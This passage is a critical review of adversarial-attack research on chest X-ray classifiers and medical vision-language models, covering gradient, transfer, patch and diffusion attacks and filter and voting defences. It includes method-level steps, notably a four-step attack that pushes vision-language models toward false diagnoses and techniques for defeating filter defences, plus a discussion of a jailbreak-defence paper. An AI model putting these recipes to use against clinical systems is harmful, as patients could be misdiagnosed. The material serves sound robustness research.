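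Ma and colleagues conclude that medical models are easier to attack than models for photographs, which they say often require ε above 8/255. But that figure is for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer and are therefore harder than their own attacks, where any wrong answer counted as a success.

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the fragility. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels where small changes affect the loss most, covered larger areas in some medical images than in photographs. They accept that this is only a partial explanation, since some photographs also have complex textures.

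Ma and colleagues argue that medical image models are easier to attack mainly because networks designed for a thousand kinds of everyday objects are too complex for a simple medical task. They plotted the loss around example images along two directions, one from the model's own gradient and one from the gradients of separately trained models. The loss rose very sharply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. These plots are direct evidence of the steepness that theory predicts should matter, although they cover only a few images. The evidence that oversized networks cause the steepness is weaker, because Ma and colleagues did not compare networks of different sizes on the same task.

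They also found the attacks easy to detect. A simple detector that used the network's internal activations separated attacked chest images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.99, apparently because the perturbations drew the network's attention to regions unrelated to the disease. None of the attacks tried to avoid the detector, though, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who did.

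### Eighteen labels and three datasets

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to 2021 and found most of them too narrow. All 16 drew their conclusions from a single dataset, nine tested only one architecture, and nine reduced the diagnosis to a yes-or-no question. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but limited them to few steps and small perturbations. Only two tested a strong defence, while five tested defences that were weak or already broken.

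Their own experiment used 18-output models, most of them from TorchXRayVision. Six were DenseNet-121 networks, five of which were each trained on a single public dataset: ChestX-ray14 (also called NIH), CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC, or RSNA. The sixth was trained on a combination of the first three. The researchers drew 5,120 random images from each test dataset and attacked them with 25 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. The table gives k-robust accuracy on ChestX-ray14 images. "Transferred" means that the attacker computed the perturbation on one of the other five models.

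| Training data | Top-1, white-box | Top-1, transferred | Top-1, aimed at improbable labels | Top-3, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 2.69% | 21.41% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 1.19% | 6.28% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 0.19% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 0.69% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 0% | 21.16% |
| Combined | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 3.00% | 32.12% |

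Ghamizi and colleagues use these figures to argue that robustness varies greatly with training data and that earlier claims of a 100% success rate for PGD are "far from true". The NIH model has the best top-1 accuracy, but the PadChest and combined models keep more of the correct labels in their top three. The NIH model's top-1 score also depended on the test images, at 34.38% on CheXpert images and 3.31% on PadChest images.

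The improbable-label attack is designed to cause clinically strange mistakes. The researchers counted how often each pair of findings occurs together in ChestX-ray14, then steered PGD towards labels that rarely accompany the model's most probable one, as infiltration rarely accompanies pneumothorax. The NIH model's top-1 score fell to 2.69%, compared with 13.78% under the ordinary attack. If both attacks used the same perturbation budget, the ordinary attack missed more damaging perturbations within that budget, and 13.78% greatly overstates the model's robustness.

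Top-1 robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as ε grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, a second sign that the attacks were weak. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with ε, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. Alternatively, PGD may have raised the total loss over all 18 labels without changing the top one. Top-3 accuracy did fall over the same range, from 34.56% to 13%.

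Transferred attacks did more damage than white-box attacks to the CheXpert, RSNA and combined models, and about the same damage to the MIMIC model. White-box attacks should do at least as much damage as transferred ones, so either the white-box attacks were badly tuned or something besides the attack also lowered the scores.

One such cause could be low accuracy before any attack. Ghamizi and colleagues report that every model had an average AUROC above 0.79 on unattacked images, but they give no unattacked top-1 or top-3 accuracy in either version of the paper. Under their formal definition, that accuracy could be low even for an excellent classifier. More than half of the images in ChestX-ray14 have none of the 14 findings, so they have no true top label, and any match is due to chance. An image with one finding has two arbitrary labels in its "true" top three. A perfect classifier would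 match the real finding and, on average, about 0.24 of a label from the two arbitrary ones, for a top-3 score of roughly 41%. Random guessing among 18 labels scores about 6% for top-1 and 17% for top-3, not far from many of the figures in the table.

The paper elsewhere describes k-robust accuracy as a comparison with the model's original prediction, which would make the baseline 100% and mean that the attacks did a great deal of damage. Under the formal definition, however, it is impossible to tell how much the attacks lowered the scores. The finding that one dataset and one metric are not enough to rank models is still sound, but the claim that some models resist attack is not well supported.

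### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on a substitute, or surrogate, model and hope that it transfers. Finlayson and colleagues independently trained a second ResNet-50 and used it to attack the first. Accuracy on chest radiographs fell from 94.9% to 15.1%, and AUROC fell to 0.014. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues transferred gradient attacks between their two architectures with much less effect, leaving accuracies of 43% to 59%. Always answering "no finding" would have scored 53.5% on their test set, so the attacks made the models about as useful as no model but didn't reliably reverse their answers.

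In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested what helps attacks transfer from a surrogate network to a target. They trained DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 networks on ChestX-ray14 and varied three things: whether the networks started from ImageNet or random weights, whether target and surrogate shared training images, and whether they shared an architecture. They set ε to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 2.5 grey levels. The AUROCs below are averages over FGSM and PGD and over both target architectures.

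| Starting weights | Surrogate's training data | Architecture | AUROC before attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Same as target | Same | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Same as target | Different | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Random | Same as target | Same | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Random | Same as target | Different | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Random | Different patients | Same | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Random | Different patients | Different | 0.75 | 0.65 |
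| Random | Half as many different patients | Different | 0.75 | 0.69 |

How well an attack built on a surrogate model transfers to a target depends heavily on how similar the two models are. When they share training data, architecture and ImageNet weights, the attacked model ranks patients worse than chance, but its performance drops only slightly when they share none of these. Finlayson and colleagues used a surrogate with the same architecture and ImageNet starting point as the target, which helps to explain why they found such strong transfer. Many developers use ImageNet weights and public data by default, so conditions that favour an attacker are common.

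Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers avoid standard components and disclose less about a system's design, though only as a complement to explicit defences.

Their control also tests a central prediction of the theory. They randomly shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the size of the change but destroys its match with the gradient. At ε = 0.02, FGSM lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.55. The shuffled version left it at 0.75, which shows that the damage came from the direction of the perturbation.

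The paper disputes the view that medical models are very easy to attack. Its first authors compared original and attacked radiographs side by side and could already see a subtle change at ε = 0.02, before the transferred attacks had reached full strength. The perturbations were easier to see in chest radiographs than in retinal photographs or tissue slides. But the first authors knew what to look for, and a radiologist normally has no original for comparison.

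*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, tested 3,500 combinations of model, attack, budget and dataset, including CheXpert. On CheXpert, attacks transferred between convolutional networks succeeded 52.8% of the time, while those transferred between vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other directly, succeeded 100% of the time. The study adds less than its size suggests because all seven networks had ImageNet weights and no training on medical images, so they had never learned to recognise any chest disease. It also counts every wrong answer after the perturbation as a success and does not report accuracy without an attack.

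Many of those "successes" were therefore probably errors that the models would have made anyway. This would explain why the success rate of transferred attacks on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as ε rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues take this as evidence that success depends little on perturbation size, which conflicts with the results of both Ma and Bortsova. Their most effective transferred attack, at 92.3%, combined gradients from all the surrogates in a family. Since the same networks also served as targets, this attack seems to have used the target's own gradients, in which case it isn't a black-box attack.

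With a surrogate model, an attacker doesn't need the target model but must still compute a separate perturbation for each radiograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image. Pal and colleagues, whose own attack uses an image-generating diffusion model, cite universal perturbations as evidence that attack patterns can generalise across images.

Finlayson and colleagues tested a visible version, an adversarial patch. They optimised a single patch to push the classifier towards a chosen diagnosis on average over the training images, whatever the patch's position or rotation. It cut accuracy on test radiographs to 0%. A patch made on a surrogate model cut it to 9.7%, slightly lower than their transferred PGD attack did. As a control, they made patches from the real radiographs that the model had assigned most confidently to the target class. With these,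 accuracy stayed at 92.1%, but AUROC fell to 0.539, close to guessing. Covering part of the chest with a large foreign object was therefore enough to ruin the model's ranking of patients, and the optimised patch reversed it.

### Vision-language and foundation models

Newer systems often build on foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Of these, researchers have so far mainly attacked vision-language models, which take an image with text and answer in words. Many vision-language models build on CLIP-style networks, which learn to match images with captions. This could help attackers, who can use public CLIP models as surrogates for closed systems.

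Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, exploit this. Their attack works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a false but plausible diagnosis for the image, and the attacker prints it as text on a blank white picture.
2. A segmentation tool outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack selects ten square patches outside it.
3. Over 300 gradient steps, with ε = 16/255, the attack changes only those patches, so that four public CLIP models represent the medical image as similar to the picture of the false diagnosis.
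4. An extra term in the loss draws the surrogate's attention away from the diseased area and towards the patches.

The attack was tested on 1,000 medical images of several kinds, and a language model scored how far each answer had moved toward a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The score was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, and 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model that Google has since replaced. At ε = 4/255, the scores were 0.43 and 0.33. The attack can therefore work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen, though less effectively.

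In a separate test on 100 chest radiographs, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on BioMedLLaMA-Vision, a medical model. Any wrong class counted as a success, as in the study by Curl and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often the model was wrong before the attack. They describe the changes as imperceptible, but three medical interns gave the attack an average of only 3.5 for preserving image quality, and a limit of 16 grey levels is large for a radiograph.

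Three other recent studies bear on chest radiographs less directly:

- Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, tested question answering over eight kinds of medical image. Their adversarially trained model kept 84.45% accuracy under attack, 59 percentage points more than the comparison model, which therefore managed only about 25%. The figures pool all eight kinds of image.
- *CoDA* (2026) searches for damaging combinations of changes that an imaging pipeline could plausibly introduce. X-ray appeared the most vulnerable of three modalities, and for several models, combinations that included distortion succeeded almost every time. Because the search looks for the worst combination, it does not measure how often ordinary processing causes errors.
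- *CoRPA* (2025) alters the clinical concepts in a radiology report and has an image generator draw a new radiograph from it. This produced 14,360 images, four for each test case. A new radiograph may really show a different disease, so someone has to check that the classifier's changed answer is wrong.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) has the most useful design for comparing chest X-ray foundation models. It tests a medical CLIP model on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest, and reports AUROC on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD. Such tests are still uncommon, and Pal and colleagues note that attack research on chest radiographs remains limited even as foundation models move closer to clinical use.

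### What laboratory attacks can establish

A successful attack proves that some perturbation within the stated budget changes the model's prediction. The near-total failures that Finlayson's and Ma's groups recorded under white-box attack are therefore hard to dismiss, even if one doubts their baselines. Rankings of models by robust accuracy are much less reliable, since a model may score higher only because the attack was poorly suited to it.

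These experiments cannot give the rate of misdiagnosis in a hospital, which depends on whether anyone has the motive and access to alter images, and on whether the perturbation changes before it reaches the classifier. Bortsova and colleagues explicitly assume that the altered image goes straight into the network. In a hospital, compression, cropping or shrinking could weaken a perturbation of one or two grey levels.

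Most of the chest classifiers in these experiments are also research models built from public data. A commercial product may use private data and an unusual design, which would weaken transferred attacks but would not protect against an attacker who obtains the model itself. The only way to find out how a product behaves under attack is to attack it through its real input and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the same images before the attack.

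## A single-model audit: blur and voting under a fast gradient attack

In May 2026 Gabriel and Yusuf published a small test of one chest X-ray classifier. They attacked it, measured how far its accuracy fell, and then tried to restore the accuracy with a Gaussian blur and with voting over altered copies. They conclude that neither defence restores clinical safety and that the weakness is "architecturally embedded". The other half of their audit tests language models on clinical cases written in Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, because they are concerned with how AI is used in Nigeria's primary health centres.

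### The model

Gabriel and Yusuf fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 on 600 images from COVID-QU-Ex, 200 from each of its three classes, and tested it on 150. It was 89.3% accurate on unattacked images. Constantinou, Exarchos and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 Classification on Chest X-ray Images Using Deep Learning Methods*, trained the same architecture on all 21,715 training images and reached 93% recall on 6,788 test images. Gabriel and Yusuf came within about four points of that with less than 3% of the training data, so the task is probably fairly easy.

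COVID-19 may be easy to identify partly because a network could recognise the repository that supplied most of those images. This would help much less in telling the other two classes apart, because the "normal" and "other pneumonia" images come largely from the same three collections, according to Constantinou and colleagues. Gabriel and Yusuf's classifier misclassified only images from the other two classes, which is consistent with this explanation but also with COVID-19 simply being easier to see.

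### How far accuracy fell

The headline result is a fall from 89.3% to 62.0% under FGSM with ε = 0.021. The percentages all fit a test set of 50 images per class, so it is possible to turn them back into counts:

| Class | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 50 (100%) | 36 (72%) | 14 |
| Other pneumonia | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) | 10 |
| Normal | 39 (78%) | 21 (42%) | 18 |
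| All | 134 (89.3%) | 92 (61.3%) | 42 |

The class figures add up to 61.3%, not 62.0%, a minor difference of one image. They may come from the later defence test, where the undefended score is also 61.3%.

With 150 images, the 95% confidence interval around 62% is about ±8 points, and the fall is far too large to be chance. Comparisons between classes are much less certain, because with 50 images per class the interval around each attacked score is 12 to 14 points either way. The data can't show, for example, that COVID-19 images are more vulnerable to the attack than other pneumonia images. The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Gabriel and Yusuf report one model, and training on a different 600 images could have produced a noticeably different one.

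The attack may have done more damage than the 62.0% accuracy suggests. Gabriel and Yusuf generated it with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library of attacks and defences. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) explains that the library's untargeted attack pushes an image away from the model's own prediction unless the user supplies the labels. The model misclassified 16 of the 150 images before the attack. On those, the default attack pushes the image away from a wrong answer and can accidentally produce the right one. If Gabriel and Yusuf used the default, the number of images that the model got right both before and after the attack could be from 77 to 93, or 51% to 62% of the test set.

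### No threshold at 0.021

Gabriel and Yusuf say their findings establish a "quantitative failure envelope", and they want one published for every clinical AI system. But the first non-zero ε they tried was 0.021, so accuracy might have collapsed at a tenth of that or declined steadily between 0 and 0.021. Ma and colleagues' models lost most of their accuracy to FGSM at a far smaller stated budget.

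At ε = 0.043, about twice the budget, accuracy was 64.0%, only three images higher than before. That rise means little, but it is more interesting that accuracy didn't fall further. Ghamizi and colleagues' top-1 scores also didn't fall as ε grew, and here too one possible reason is that the attack was weak, since FGSM's single step may have overshot. The 62.0% is best read as an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, and PGD would very likely have lowered it.

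A clipping error could also explain a sudden drop followed by a plateau. ART clips each attacked image to a range of valid pixel values that the user specifies. ImageNet normalisation stretches pixel values to run from roughly −2 to 2.4. If someone passes in normalised images but tells the library that valid values run from 0 to 1, the clipping turns more than three quarters of the grey scale black or white. Accuracy would then fall at the first non-zero ε and change little as ε grew. The reported figures neither prove this error nor rule it out. A simple control would settle the question by shuffling each perturbation's values among the pixels, as Bortsova and colleagues did, and running the result through the same code. If accuracy still fell to about 62%, the gradient would not be responsible.

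### How large the perturbation was

The same uncertainty affects the size of ε, which is about 5.5 grey levels if Gabriel and Yusuf attacked the original pixels but only about 1.2 if they attacked normalised ones. Their paper doesn't make clear which they did, and the library allows either. According to Nicolae and colleagues, the library's own normalisation is off by default, so ε applies to whatever values the user passes in.

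The attack's name adds a smaller ambiguity. Gabriel and Yusuf call it the Fast Gradient Method, a name some researchers reserve for versions with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget. Gabriel and Yusuf almost certainly used the ℓ∞ version, because an ℓ2 budget of 0.021 over 150,528 input numbers would allow a total change nearly 400 times smaller than the ℓ∞ attack's.

Gabriel and Yusuf's statement that the perturbation is imperceptible to the human eye depends on the choice of pixel scale. In Bortsova and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, changes of about 2.5 grey levels were visible. A change of 1.2 levels would probably escape notice, but a change of 5.5 levels, which Gabriel and Yusuf's description implies, might not.

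Gabriel and Yusuf also place the perturbation "within the range of natural digital artefacts". Their experiment tested only a perturbation aimed along the gradient, and random noise of the same size usually does far less harm. The result therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which a reader could easily draw from that phrase, that ordinary compression or scanner noise might lower the classifier's accuracy by 27 points. For the comparison with artefacts, they cite *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* by Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), which their reference list attributes to "Kaviani et al." The survey's abstract describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, but a natural artefact that is just as small need not be as harmful.

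### Blur and voting

For the defence test, Gabriel and Yusuf computed the perturbations against the bare network, then either blurred each attacked image or had the network vote on five randomly shifted or flipped copies of it. They didn't try either defence on clean images, which leaves two gaps in the results:

| Images | No defence | Gaussian blur | Voting over five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 89.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
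| Attacked, ε = 0.021 | 61.3% | 34.7% | 72.7% |

Blurring left 52 of 150 images correct, where guessing would get about 50. We can't tell why without the accuracy on clean blurred images, which is missing. If that figure is 36%, the blur removed nearly all of the attack's effect but made the radiographs too degraded to classify reliably. If it is 85%, the blur made the attack much more effective. In the first case, a gentler blur or training on blurred images might make the defence work, but the second would need a different response.

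The first case seems much more likely. Blurring should weaken a perturbation whose signs change from pixel to pixel. If the signs were independent, a blur with σ = 1 pixel would shrink the perturbation's typical strength to about 28%. Real perturbations are less random, but averaging seems unlikely to make them so much stronger. Blur alone can also fool a chest classifier, as Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues showed by using it as an attack.

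A programming detail could also explain the result. Gabriel and Yusuf used the Gaussian filter from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Given a single σ, this filter by default blurs along every axis of the input array. For a single radiograph, the axes are height, width and colour channel, and blurring across the channels would do little harm because they are copies of the same grey image. But programmers often stack many images into one array, with an extra axis that runs from patient to patient. With σ = 1, blurring along that axis would replace each radiograph with a mixture of about 40% from the patient's own image, 24% from each of the two neighbouring patients, and most of the rest from the next two. A network would probably fail to diagnose such mixtures correctly. The paper doesn't specify which axes the filter covered. Gabriel and Yusuf state that their code is public,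 so this should be easy to check, as should the pixel scale and the clipping range.

Voting did better, raising correct answers from 92 to 109 and so recovering 17 of the 42 images lost to the attack. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, but both scores come from the same 150 images, so they should be compared image by image. A net gain of 17 would be statistically significant at the 5% level unless more than half of the images had changed between right and wrong. That seems unlikely, so the gain is probably real, at least against this attack.

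However, the attack was not adaptive. Flipping the image moves the perturbation to the other side of the chest, away from where it was meant to act. An attacker who expected voting could look for a perturbation that works on most of the copies. ART already had the tools for this in version 1.0. Nicolae and colleagues describe a component that averages gradients over random transformations of the image. They also explain that the library can compute gradients through a preprocessing step such as a filter, or approximate them where it can't.

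An adaptive attack would probably lower the 72.7% accuracy, so the missing test doesn't undermine Gabriel and Yusuf's verdict on voting. Even when the attacker ignored the voting, their version gave 41 of 150 patients the wrong diagnosis. Their verdict on blur is also a fair description of what they ran, but it is a poor basis for rejecting filters in general, because a badly chosen or wrongly applied filter would have produced the same number.

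The paper also states that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, failed too, but its table of defence results has no figure for it. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the training raised accuracy a little, left it unchanged or lowered it, so the claim shouldn't count as evidence.

The failure of two defences also does not show that the weakness is "architecturally embedded". Showing that would require a comparison with at least one other architecture trained on the same images. The tiny training set is an obvious alternative explanation, which Gabriel and Yusuf raise themselves when they warn of overfitting.

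### "Provably ineffective"

Gabriel and Yusuf go further and call smoothing "provably ineffective", citing Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. That paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. Its main result is a proof that one form of smoothing works, and it contains no proof that smoothing fails.

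The method makes many copies of a prompt, hides a random selection of the user's words in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the prompt is safe to answer. Suppose the prompt has 100 words (strictly, tokens, the units of text that a language model processes), each copy keeps ten of them, and the attacker has altered one. Then 90% of the copies don't contain the altered word, so the model's votes on those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. At worst, the attacker can move ten percentage points of the vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 20 points is safe whatever the altered word is.

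In general, if ρ is the share of copies that contain none of the altered words, the lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their printed theorem and their algorithm require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is 100 percentage points lower. Their certified radii may therefore be too large, but the argument for a guarantee still holds under the stricter condition.

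Their statements about images are even harder to reconcile with the citation. They state that classical randomised smoothing can certify image classifiers. They object to using it on text, because words are discrete and there is no obvious way to add a small amount of continuous noise to one. A hurried reader might mistake this objection for a general finding that Gaussian smoothing doesn't work.

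There is also a confusion between blur filtering and randomised smoothing. Gabriel and Yusuf tested a blur filter but not randomised smoothing, and Cheng and colleagues discuss neither blur filters nor chest radiographs. The lack of a guarantee for blur doesn't prove that it fails. Gabriel and Yusuf's experiment can't prove that either, let alone that randomised smoothing fails.

### Scale and realism

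Gabriel and Yusuf note that white-box access may overstate the risk in practice, that 200 training images per class may have caused overfitting, and that working on one laptop with 16 GB of memory limited the number of test images. They call for larger test groups, real patient records and black-box attacks.

The point about white-box access is reasonable, but the experiment understates what an attacker with that access could do. Someone who had the network's weights would have no reason to stop after a single gradient step. The 62.0% therefore applies to an unusual attacker who has complete access to the model but makes very little use of it.

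Limited hardware is a weaker justification for testing only a subset of the images. Constantinou and colleagues used a personal computer with the same amount of memory and no usable graphics card to train five networks on the full dataset. Testing with FGSM takes much less computation than training. Running the attack on all 6,788 test images would have narrowed the confidence interval from about eight points to just over one.

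If the clipping range was right, the audit shows that an attack run on a laptop can reduce the accuracy of a standard network tuned on a few hundred public images by more than a quarter. A small clinic or a local developer could realistically build such a network. In the test set, the attack raised the number of missed COVID-19 cases from 0 to 14 of 50, and the number of healthy people given a diagnosis of pneumonia or COVID-19 from 11 to 29 of 50.

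## Experiments with image filtering and adversarial training

Gabriel and Yusuf's classifier correctly classified only 34.7% of attacked images after a Gaussian blur, and the cause of this low accuracy is unclear without a score for clean blurred images. Other researchers have tested filters more thoroughly, and some accounted for the filter when computing their attacks. Filters do badly in those tests. Adversarial training does better, but the term covers different procedures, and the improvement depends on which one the researchers used.

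### What a blur removes

A Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter, which means that it keeps gradual changes in brightness and weakens rapid ones. Any image is a sum of light and dark stripes of many widths. The blur multiplies the contrast of each set of stripes by roughly exp(−2π²σ²/p²), where p is the width in pixels of one light stripe plus one dark one. With σ = 1 pixel:

| Width of one light-dark pair | Size on a 35 cm radiograph shrunk to 224 pixels | Contrast left after the blur |
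|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 3 mm | about 1% |
| 4 pixels | 6 mm | 29% |
| 8 pixels | 12–13 mm | 73% |
| 16 pixels | 25 mm | 93% |

Because FGSM chooses a sign for each pixel separately, much of its perturbation is usually fine-grained, and the blur removes that part. An enlarged heart or a large effusion is many pixels wide and survives, but some signs of disease are as fine as the perturbation. In a pneumothorax, the edge of the collapsed lung often shows only as a thin line. After the blur, a line one pixel wide keeps about 40% of its contrast, and a spot one pixel across keeps 16%.

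Besides removing detail, blurring weakens a network's response to edges. The early layers detect edges, and the later layers have learned how strong those responses usually are. Most of these networks, including DenseNet-121, also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages collected during training. Those averages don't fit the weaker responses from a blurred radiograph, so the later layers receive values unlike any they received in training. A network can therefore fail on a blurred image that a radiologist would read without trouble. Training on blurred images should fix most of this mismatch, but it can't restore the thin line that blurring removed.

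Rao and colleagues made the measurement missing from the audit, though with a different filter. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with near neighbours and then denoises the image. On unattacked CheXpert images, it reduced the AUROC of their DenseNet-121 from 0.878 to 0.703. PGD with ε = 4/255, computed without the filter, lowered that by only a further 0.015, to 0.688. The filter thus stopped almost all of the attack, but a hospital that used it would lose 0.175 of AUROC even if its images were never attacked.

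### Attacking through the filter

Filters often look effective against an attacker who doesn't know about them. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a printed-style patch that fooled an object detector until a 3 × 3 Gaussian blur raised the detector's average confidence by 0.640. The patch was not designed to withstand blur, and the paper leaves blur-resistant patches for future work.

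*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested a blur that averages each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the image. The blur stopped FGSM attacks. But convolutional networks already perform this kind of operation, so an attacker can treat the blur as an extra first layer of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, their attack needed no larger a perturbation than it had without the blur.

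The calculation is short. Write B for the blur and z = Bx for the blurred image. By the chain rule,

∇x J(θ, Bx, y) = Bᵀ ∇z J(θ, z, y).

A Gaussian blur is symmetric, so Bᵀ is the same blur again, apart from small differences at the image border. Each step of the attack is then:

1. Blur the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the blurred image.
3. Blur that gradient.
4. Move each unblurred pixel in the direction given by the sign of the blurred gradient, staying within ε.

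Step 3 discards the fine patterns that the filter would have erased anyway and keeps the broad ones that will get through.

How much the blur still helps depends on what the classifier relies on. The earlier linear classifier has 50,176 weights of ±0.001, and a perturbation with ε = 0.0214 could shift its score by 1.07. If the signs of the weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, an attacker who ignores a blur with σ = 1 shifts the score by about 0.17, and one who allows for it shifts the score by about 0.24. Neither shift is enough to misdiagnose the healthy patient with s = −0.5. If the weights instead keep the same sign across blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the shift is still about 0.97, which is enough. The classifier with random signs is safer, but it depends on detail that the blur destroys, so it would be nearly useless on blurred radiographs. A classifier that still works after blurring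 must use broad patterns, which an attacker can also change.

JPEG compression is harder to attack in this way because it rounds numbers. A rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to choose a perturbation. Researchers call this gradient masking. The classifier's errors remain, but the usual method fails to find them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can defeat image compression using only an approximate gradient. The attacker compresses the image when computing the network's output, but computes the gradient as though compression had left the image unchanged. If a defence transforms images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations.

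Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, whose designers had presented them as robust to white-box attack. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the techniques broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. One of the six was a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression, cropping, and coarser pixel values. Its designers had reported more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet for the best transformation, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. The stronger of the two defences that didn't mask gradients was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255.

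Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking, which are useful for reading other papers:

- A single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or an unlimited one doesn't succeed every time.

Some of these have already appeared in this literature in tests of undefended models, where a badly tuned attack is the more likely cause. Either cause makes the measured robustness too high.

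Some attacks get past a filter even though they were not designed to. The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) shifts pixels slightly instead of adding noise, so a filter has little fine noise to remove. A 3 × 3 average filter restored accuracy to only 45% and 50% on two CIFAR-10 networks.

### A diffusion attack on radiographs

Pal and colleagues built an attack on chest radiographs that also avoids adding noise directly. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that produces a picture by removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt:

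1. Compress the radiograph into the generator's internal code and add noise to that code.
2. Write the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word with no fixed meaning.
3. Have the generator remove the noise, guided by the prompt, and decode the result into a new radiograph.
4. Run the classifier on the new radiograph and compute the gradient of the attacker's objective.
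5. Use the gradient to adjust only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and repeat.

The classifier and the generator stay fixed. The attacker can alter the image only by changing how the generator interprets the prompt, so the changes tend to look like anatomy or ordinary variation in exposure. The method favours images close to the original but sets no fixed limit ε on the perturbation.

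Pal and colleagues compared this with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. They attacked three networks on two tasks, detecting atelectasis alone and classifying 15 disease labels. The figures are AUROCs.

| Task | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.7931 | 0.4986 | 0.4531 | 0.4496 | 0.3885 |
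| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.7561 | 0.7327 | 0.7451 | 0.6894 | 0.5646 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.6777 | 0.6494 | 0.6625 | 0.5337 | 0.4032 |
| Multi-disease | DenseNet | 0.8319 | 0.5230 | 0.5641 | 0.5373 | 0.4878 |
| Multi-disease | ResNet | 0.7810 | 0.5164 | 0.5027 | 0.5380 | 0.4531 |
| Multi-disease | EfficientNet | 0.7989 | 0.5232 | 0.4959 | 0.5080 | 0.4441 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row, but the pixel attacks it beat were weak. FGSM did more damage than PGD in three of the six rows, which is the first symptom on Athalye and colleagues' list. Finlayson and colleagues' PGD reduced the AUROC of a pneumothorax classifier to zero with ε = 0.02, while PGD here barely affected two of the three atelectasis networks. Pal and colleagues don't state the ε they used, but it can't have been tiny, because they describe the FGSM noise as conspicuous. The FGSM images averaged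 0.516 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, and the diffusion images averaged 0.908. The experiment shows that the diffusion attack can do harm while leaving the radiograph looking natural, but not that it is stronger than a well-tuned PGD.

The attack also seems to have failed quite often. In the atelectasis task, an attack succeeds if it pushes the probability to the wrong side of 0.5. If that had worked on every image, every patient with atelectasis would have ranked below every patient without it, and the AUROC would have been 0, but the lowest AUROC was 0.3885.

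The experiment also lacks a control. Compressing a radiograph, adding noise and decoding it alters fine detail with any prompt. Running the images through the generator with an ordinary prompt would have shown how much of the drop came from this processing and how much from the attack.

For the defences, Pal and colleagues report one set of multi-disease AUROCs. The undefended figures match those of EfficientNet, whose clean AUROC was 0.7989.

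| Attack | No defence | Gaussian blur | JPEG compression | Adversarial training, 50% attacked samples | Adversarial training, 75% attacked samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
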